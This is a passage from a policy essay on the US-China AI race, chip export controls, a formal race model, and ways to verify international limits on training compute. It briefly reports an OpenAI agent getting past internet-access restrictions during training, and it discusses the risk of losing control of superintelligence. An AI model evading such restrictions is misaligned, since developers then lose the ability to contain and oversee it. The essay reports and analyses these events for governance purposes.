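His plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access, which Anthropic has promised to do regardless of what other companies do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help for this, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify the other side's compliance.

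In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington to keep holding China back by refusing to sell it advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling, and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", the phrase that Biden's officials used. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own.

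America's lead over China is too small for the extra year or two Amodei wants. If the lead is seven months, a one-year pause leaves the two countries level only if Chinese developers work at 58 per cent of their normal speed, and a two-year pause only if they work at 29 per cent. Unless export controls become far more effective, China would have to slow down as well. Amodei presents agreement with Beijing as the hardest part of his plan, and on these figures it is close to indispensable.

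Anthropic has lobbied hard on chip policy. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who now works for the company, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic credits export controls with defending the American lead in compute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives another reason to want time: political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

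*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has something to gain if everyone slows down together. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but the proposal would be more persuasive if it came from a company that was losing.

### A model of the race

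*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formalizes the claim that close competition breeds recklessness. Both sides of the debate over racing cite it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Disaster happens with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

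Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's skill, what the leader does depends on its lead over the team just behind it, Δ. That team can overtake only by being less careful than the leader, and must cut its safety to just under s − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore overtake whenever es is greater than Δ, and the most care that the leader can take without losing is

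s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the chance falls to 60 per cent. It falls by exactly as much if the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls by half.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not write about chip controls, but their formula can represent both sides of the debate. Supporters of controls want to increase Δ, the leader's lead, while advocates of restraint think controls increase e, the enmity between competitors. A policy that raised both by a third would not improve safety, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

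In the model, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the three researchers. Take two teams with total enmity and a maximum skill of 1. If neither team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, the average gap in skill between them is a third, and the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety it has to cut to get ahead, while a team without that information takes on more risk with any cut and doesn't know whether the cut will decide the race.

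More teams also increase the danger. With three teams, the two figures become 67 and 75 per cent.

The model makes the strong assumptions that one team wins everything in a single race, that teams cannot make deals, and that they agree on how dangerous a given shortcut is. Real developers release new models every few months, make money from second place, and disagree about the danger, so a developer just behind has less reason to gamble than the model implies. But a slower rival still finishes its own system eight months later, perhaps with no precautions. A careful leader would then have to use its head start to protect everyone else, and the model doesn't cover how.

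In the model, the only gap that matters to the leader is its lead over the team directly behind it. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If they are first and second, pushing a third-place Chinese company further behind gives the leader no more reason to slow down, at least when every team knows where the others stand.

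Under Amodei's proposal, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and the American labs would stop racing each other. Their nearest rival would then be Chinese, and their lead over it would determine how much they could slow down. By protecting that lead, chip controls could give them time to be careful. Without coordination, the controls mostly protect a lead that American companies are using to compete with one another.

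### What safety rules cost and what chip sales cost

Opponents of safety laws often make the buffer argument in reverse, saying that America's lead is precious and regulators must not waste it. Scott Alexander tried to put numbers on this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written for his blog Astral Codex Ten shortly before 2026. He started from the premise that America has ten times China's computing power, which he took to mean a lead of one or two years.

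Alexander first estimated the cost of the safety laws then under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. From the budgets of two non-profit testing organisations, he guessed that testing would cost a developer about $25 million. This is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected the next large model to cost to train. People in the laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the share to about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for later demands, which might include outside audits and location checks on chips. Together, these costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

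He then compared chip policies, using the Institute for Progress's projections of how much computing power America and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips, about twice as much.

With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a fall in the ratio from 10 to 9.8 shortens the leader's lead by less than three days. A fall from 31 to 10 shortens it by five months, and a fall from 10 to 2 by seven. These losses would build up gradually, because the ratios describe new chips, not those already in use. The sales figure is also a projection of what could happen, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the H200.

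Alexander used the comparison to accuse some people of inconsistency, including David Sacks, who opposed safety rules out of fear of China but supported selling it chips. The accusation seems fair, because anyone who thinks a 2 per cent increase in training costs endangers the American lead should be alarmed by a policy that could erase most of that lead.

He also doubted that safety rules shrink the lead at all. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, which also hinders Chinese spies. He worried more about laws that burden every business using AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, because he expects China to compete mainly by using AI throughout its economy.

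But the comparison covers only rules that cause little delay. Amodei's pacing would deliberately use up months of the lead, and the pause in the worked example would use up a year. Safety measures of that size would affect the lead about as much as chip policy does, so a government that wanted a pause would have to consider both.

### How developers have used the lead

If America's lead over China encouraged caution, some of that caution should be visible by now. Amodei would presumably answer that little called for caution until recently, and that the time to use the lead to slow down has only just come. The events of 2026 are therefore the best evidence, although one year of events at two or three companies can't settle much.

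In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it builds more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

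That makes the buffer argument company policy. It supports the premise that a developer with a rival close behind cannot be cautious, or at least shows that a company known for caution believes it. It gives less support to the idea that a lead over China would be used to slow down, because the competitor need not be Chinese. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, Anthropic has no obligation to pause, however far China has fallen behind.

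That summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

After similar but less severe incidents, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, and all work with tools, for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*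 (2026). Reuters reported that the company had also shelved its next release.

These pauses fit poorly with the buffer argument. OpenAI stopped work when, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating it, so a developer with no lead over its closest rival can still be cautious, at least for a few weeks and with the whole world watching. Each pause also followed a security failure, rather than a decision that the company could spare some of its lead over China. Two weeks is about 6 per cent of an eight-month lead, so nobody would need export controls to pause for that long.

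A supporter of controls could reply that longer pauses are different, and that executives might have resumed sooner if Chinese models had been a month behind. That is plausible, and President Trump's reaction to Amodei's essay lends it some support. He refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Kumari reports that he stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. But Trump said this when America was already ahead. He treated the lead as something to keep, and a government that reasons this way will not use a lead of any size to slow down.

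Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that America could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right. They point out that his plan needs a government that wants safety, and that the Trump administration has announced a policy of global AI dominance and shown little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

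Controls might still be worth having in case a later government uses the lead to slow down. This is a weaker argument than the claim that controls are making AI safer now.

### The objection that leading is racing

Advocates of restraint object to seeking a lead at all, because they see trying to stay ahead as racing, whatever the leader plans to do with its lead. Chinese officials cannot observe an American intention to pause, only a rival that withholds chips and whose best-known safety advocate wants the gap to be as large as possible.

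The argument applies equally to China. If only the leading country has time to be careful, then Chinese officials who worry about AI should want China to lead, and the two countries cannot both lead. Salib (2026) argues similarly in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept any agreement that leaves it permanently second.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay fit this reading. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A party newspaper would probably have attacked an American proposal anyway, so the quotation shows how Beijing presents the matter publicly but little about what its leaders fear.

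China may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it to start. Alexander, who supports the controls, similarly thinks Beijing accepts being a year or two behind in models, doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and plans to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons.

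If China is content to follow, an American lead provokes it less than advocates of restraint fear. But the lead is also less necessary, because China is less likely to race ahead if the United States pauses.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei never explains which abilities a lead would cover, how large it would be, or how long it would last. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant.

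Katzke and Futerman (2025) develop that last question into a full argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, writing from within the safety camp. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, know this, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race disastrous.

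One of their arguments is that a rival that expected to lose such a race might attack first. Another is that the race could end in losing control of the AI. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise other states would see what was coming and keep up or interfere. But very fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that can defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the race could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

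Their analysis also undercuts the idea of a safety buffer, because it implies that a lead large enough to use for safety would also be large enough to frighten China. They see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to notice what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. America could hide its progress, but the data centres, energy use and staff movements would be hard to conceal. Or China could believe that it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for America to have a lead it could use for safety.

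Katzke and Futerman distinguish a crash programme for superintelligence from the more ordinary American aim of a general advantage in technology, which they think the United States can pursue without this kind of race. Chip controls can serve either aim, and a refused shipment of H200s looks the same in both cases, so the distinction may not reassure a Chinese planner.

They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other 0. Their table appears to give the 2 to the side that holds back, which contradicts their description. If the racing side gets it, a government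 should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

This low figure is why they think imperfect checks on an agreement would be enough, but it depends heavily on one payoff. They value holding back while the other side races at 0, hardly worse than a race that both sides join. If the value is −10 instead, the required confidence rises from 11 to 58 per cent. A government that regards superintelligence as a weapon will probably think −10 is closer to the truth, and it would want better than even odds that its rival was holding back before it did the same.

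## How counting chips could verify an agreement

A government that will hold back only if its rival is probably doing the same needs a way to check. The latest US-China understanding on AI does not provide one. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this will work. A foreign inspector could hardly tell whether a person or a program had approved a strike.

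A limit on the size of AI training runs would be easier to check, because a large run needs thousands of chips that someone has to make, sell, install and power. Each side would have to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are doing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. Most of the ideas in the eight verification proposals they compared concern chips at monitored sites. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

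### How many chips it takes to break a limit

Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The lower the limit, the smaller the sites inspectors must be able to find.

Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. A run of 10^24 operations then takes

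10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

A thousand chips would finish a run of 10^24 operations in a month, and 10,000 chips would finish it in three days. A run of 10^27 operations takes a thousand times as long, so 10,000 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^27 operations could concentrate on very large data centres, while those enforcing a limit of 10^24 would have to find sites with a thousand chips or fewer.

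But a high limit would not stay useful for long, because algorithms keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. If they improve tenfold a year, that drop will happen in three years. The limit would have to fall as fast to keep that ability out of reach, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

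### Production and sales records

The simplest way to count chips is to start at the factory. Manufacturers and sellers would hand over output figures, serial numbers, invoices and shipping documents, and inspectors would use them to compile a register of chips and their owners. Governments could do this fairly soon for new chips, because the supply chain runs through so few companies. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to stop its production, which would be drastic but would not require new technology.

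Chips that already exist are harder to count. Epoch AI, which has no power to demand anybody's records, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, Koopmanschap and Barten report. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and the remainder to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which is probably far smaller because the missing chips must have many owners. But a month-long run of 10^24 operations needs only about a thousand chips.

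Companies that rent out chips also keep billing records, which show which chips each customer used, how many and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, and puts these records among the few that governments could use today. The records don't cover companies that run their own chips, and a customer can hide a large job by splitting it among several providers.

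Smuggling weakens sales records most, because smugglers falsify the documents. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but gives no figure because nobody knows how many.

### Inspections and the search for hidden sites

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, compare the serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods concludes that such visits could begin almost immediately. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

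Nuclear agreements offer good precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Inspectors also made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which took effect in 1994 with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. But inspectors need permission from the host government, which will be reluctant to admit them to a military data centre, and they can visit only the sites they know about.

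Satellites can find some of the others, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the training time from the example above.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What the cooling looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, rare on so small a building |
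| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations within a month and would look like a small hospital from above. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was very small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their dividing line of 10,000 chips rests on this single study. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than one researcher with public images.

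Electricity records have the same weakness. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company, but it could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The best evidence may then come from people, though a small site employs fewer who could talk. A builder might recognise what he has built, for example, or an engineer might report it in return for a reward and asylum.

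### Location from the delay of a signal

Location verification can show where a chip is without a visit. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most five each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

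This is precise enough to rule out some locations. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, since the nearest point is more than 2,000 kilometres away and the round trip would take over 20 milliseconds. A chip's owner cannot fake a fast answer, because no signal travels faster than light, but a slow answer may come from a distant chip, a busy network or a delay the owner added. If a chip stops answering, inspectors know that something may be wrong but not where the chip is.

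CSET compared these timed signals with video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips, and judged that signals backed by physical inspections would be the most robust and feasible. It considered the cost affordable but not trivial, and warned that people had given too little attention to the shortcomings.

The main technical weakness is the secret key. Today's chips are not built to stop a rich and patient attacker from extracting it, and someone who had the key could program a computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Most smugglers could not do this, but a state perhaps could. Even with secure keys, governments would suspect each other of hiding other functions in any device that reports a chip's position.

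Location also matters less when people can use chips remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, notes that developers can get around location checks by renting chips in another country. A rented chip would be at its registered location while somebody elsewhere used it to train a forbidden model.

### Monitoring power and networks

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, and they can learn some of this from outside the machines. The chips in a large training run constantly send one another huge updates to the model. When a finished model answers users, small groups of chips work separately, and little more than text goes in and out of each group. Training also tends to use a lot of power steadily for weeks.

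Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic from data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises training as something else, or published how often power readings alone produce false alarms. If treaty inspectors wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 innocent data centres, they would have 50 accusations to resolve between two governments that distrust each other.

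Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips so that large-scale training becomes impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry a model's answers to users but not the updates that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. Inspectors would still need access to the building to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

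Researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication, which makes slow links less of an obstacle. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheater could spread one large run over many sites of, say, 5,000 chips each.

Post-training is also a problem, because so much of it is inference, which looks like serving customers. Scher and Thiergart analyzed only the initial training of a model and accepted that agreements might one day have to cover the rest. If post-training now takes more than half of the leading laboratories' compute, as SemiAnalysis estimates, agreements probably already need to cover it.

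### Checking what the chips computed

The most direct check is for a data centre to log every computing job, with the code, the chips and the time it took. A verifier reruns some of the jobs to see whether they give the declared results, then adds up the logged time and checks whether the unlogged chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 100,000 chips has about three million chip-days available each month, and a run of 10^24 operations takes 29,000 of them, or about 1 per cent. To rule out such a run, inspectors would need a trustworthy account of more than 99 per cent of the chips' time, including time when chips were idle, broken or under repair.

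Checking for false entries takes much less work than this suggests. Suppose 1 per cent of the logged time is false and the verifier re-runs 300 slices of the log chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier would catch the cheat about 95 per cent of the time if re-running a false entry always exposed it. Even if each slice took one chip a full day to re-run, the check would take only 300 chip-days.

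The jobs would have to be re-run on computers that both governments trust, because neither would let the other's inspectors take away its models, code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. One proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another, which records everything that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of how its owner used it, and does not need a processor that both sides trust. None of these methods helps find undeclared chips.

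Hardware could eventually do more of the verification. In one design, a small secure processor sits beside each AI chip, watches the data going in and out, and can save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

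Others are less optimistic. An H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers built the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. He cites an estimate that secure metering on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

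Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least ready, and that chipmaking may become less concentrated before those methods are ready. He thinks governments should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of waiting for hardware that nobody can tamper with. That is a sensible standard if the penalty for tampering is severe, but it is unclear whether two rivals could agree on a penalty.

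Both sides would also have to trust whoever built the equipment, so they may need to develop some of it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to organise research on verification that both countries could trust. The researchers accept that the methods are not equally mature and need more testing.

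### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed attempt to put these methods into a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft that MIRI's technical governance team published in November. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto and both bound by the same limits. The agreement could last for decades.

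The draft sets three limits on training:

- Above 10^24 operations, training a new model is forbidden.
- Above 10^23 operations, further training of a model that existed before the agreement is forbidden.
- Above 10^22 operations, a developer needs approval before it starts. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site, either can refuse, and the developer must show them its code and data.

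The limit of 10^24 is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they want a margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download, but could not improve them much.

Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold is about 253,000 TPP, while the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at 12 million, 47 times as high. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They would update the register every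 90 days and announce any movement of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. With the figures used earlier in this section, 10^24 would take five years. The estimates differ because Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, and run at half their maximum speed. On the same assumptions, a hidden site of 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 in 12 days.

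The draft would use most of the methods described above, including inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running jobs. If inspectors still could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this rule makes declared sites the easier part of the problem, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place.

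Members would monitor chip production from the factory onwards and stop production at any plant they could not monitor. They would normally allow sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory can keep supplying chips long after its owner has left the agreement. Taiwan, which China claims as its own, could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

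Scher and colleagues list several doubts about their own plan. They do not think either government is worried enough to accept it. They consider data centres of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably easy, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore far below what they are confident of detecting. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring hardware would take two to five years, and know of no significant progress towards it. They concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the surveillance.

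Their largest doubt is about algorithms. They assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and point out that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of such progress. They therefore propose banning some research too, which they call unfortunate but necessary. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also check the code of monitored training runs for new methods. A developer could still invent a method in a secret data centre and use it there, but could not use it on the largest clusters without showing it to inspectors.

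Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They are uncertain whether inspectors would find a site of 1,000 chips, which could break the main limit within a month. But a model trained with 10^24 operations would be weaker than many that already exist. Training one with 10^26 operations at the same site would take almost eight years on the slower assumptions and more than three on theirs, which would give inspectors time to find the site before it became dangerous. Better algorithms shorten that time, so the claim of sufficiency depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

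### Whether verification needs export controls

Under the MIRI draft, members of the agreement could buy chips and countries outside it could not. China would be a founding member, so it could buy advanced Nvidia chips as long as they went to monitored sites. Current American export controls restrict China regardless of what it agrees to about AI. An agreement like MIRI's therefore needs export controls on non-members but not the current American controls on China. The American controls could still affect how easy a later agreement would be to verify.

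Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls help by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, because fewer governments then have to cooperate with inspectors. Controls may also leave fewer chips to find inside China, if they reduce the total there rather than only changing who makes them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats export controls and production limits as one of three parts of a regime, alongside tracking and restrictions built into hardware, and the regime is liable to collapse if any part is missing. However, the paper describes worldwide rules to stop dangerous training, not one country's attempt to stay ahead.

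Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of where chips are, while only three include export controls on AI chips. Some of the five without export controls deal only with methods of checking and may have left controls out for that reason. Still, the comparison shows that people who design verification systems regard a register as more basic than export controls.

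Scher and Thiergart also suggest that strong controls, together with very good protection against model theft, could make an international agreement unnecessary for a while, because the United States could regulate the most advanced AI at home if nobody else could build it. They wrote this in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1. Chinese models are now six to eight months behind, so such a period would be short.

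The argument against controls is that they hide the chips inspectors would need to count. When a Chinese company buys chips openly from Nvidia, the seller has an invoice and a serial number. When it buys them from smugglers who have replaced the labels, the records are missing or false, and the company has a strong reason to keep quiet about the chips even after the two governments reach an agreement. When it buys from Huawei, the records are in China. The Straits Times reports Bessent as saying that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own supply of chips. Inspectors could count Chinese-made chips only if Beijing opened its factories to them.

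Renting abroad may be the clearest case. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia uses chips on someone else's premises, and the owner has billing records of the kind Ansari considers ready for use. If the November rule pushes that work back to China, foreign governments will see less of it. But the rule also gives data centres everywhere a reason to identify their customers, which many had no need to do before. That would improve the records on everyone who still rents.

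The effect of American chip controls on concealment is easy to exaggerate, because China might hide some of its chips anyway. Its armed forces will not publish a list of their computers, whatever the United States allows Nvidia to sell. China also wants its own chip industry for several reasons, so only the production that the controls caused should count as a drawback of the controls.

Epoch AI or a government could repeat the count of chips by owner every year to see whether the untraced share, now about 22 per cent, rises after controls tighten and falls after they loosen. A more specific test is whether Chinese companies replace the chips they rented in Malaysia, and with what. If they mostly switch to Nvidia chips that no seller has recorded, the controls are making verification harder, but if they mostly do without, there are fewer chips to verify.

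The most useful evidence would come from China's response to a request for access. The two governments could each declare a few data centres and one chip factory, and let the other side's inspectors compare the declarations with sales records and electricity use. Each could also hide a cluster of 1,000 chips to test whether the other could find it. If China agreed to open a factory making Huawei's chips, inspectors could count Chinese chips as well as American ones, and past export controls would matter little for verification. If it refused, inspectors would have to rely on foreign suppliers' records, which would omit every chip that China bought from smugglers or made itself.

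## Chip tracking as export policing and as mutual inspection

A chip's response to a timed signal from a server in Singapore reveals roughly where the chip is. An American export agency that receives this information from the server can use it to help catch smugglers. If the American and Chinese governments run the server together, each can use the same information to help check that the other is keeping an agreement.

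Export policing can tolerate failures that mutual inspection cannot. A smuggler can defeat the signal by disconnecting the chip, but export officials then know which buyer to visit and whose next order to refuse. Treaty inspectors have to find the missing chip, because a government that has hidden a thousand chips already has what it wanted. Inspectors also face a stronger opponent, since a state may be able to extract a chip's secret key and most smugglers cannot. Export policing is also one-way, since the United States tracks chips abroad but nobody tracks chips in the United States. The tracking rules now before Congress follow this model.

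### What the Chip Security Act would require

Support for tracking comes largely from people who want the export ban enforced. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, that is about 32,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^24 operations in a day if they were all in one place. FDD Action argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale without technical help.

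The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, whose leading sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

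The June text gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies send abroad. Commerce can choose among four:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that controls the chips or from another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed signals to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
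- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Location signals have thus gone from a requirement to an option. Senator Elizabeth Warren has said the bill means that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but under the June text an annual visit by an auditor could be enough. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a signed statement from an American cloud company and demand signals from a little-known firm in Malaysia.

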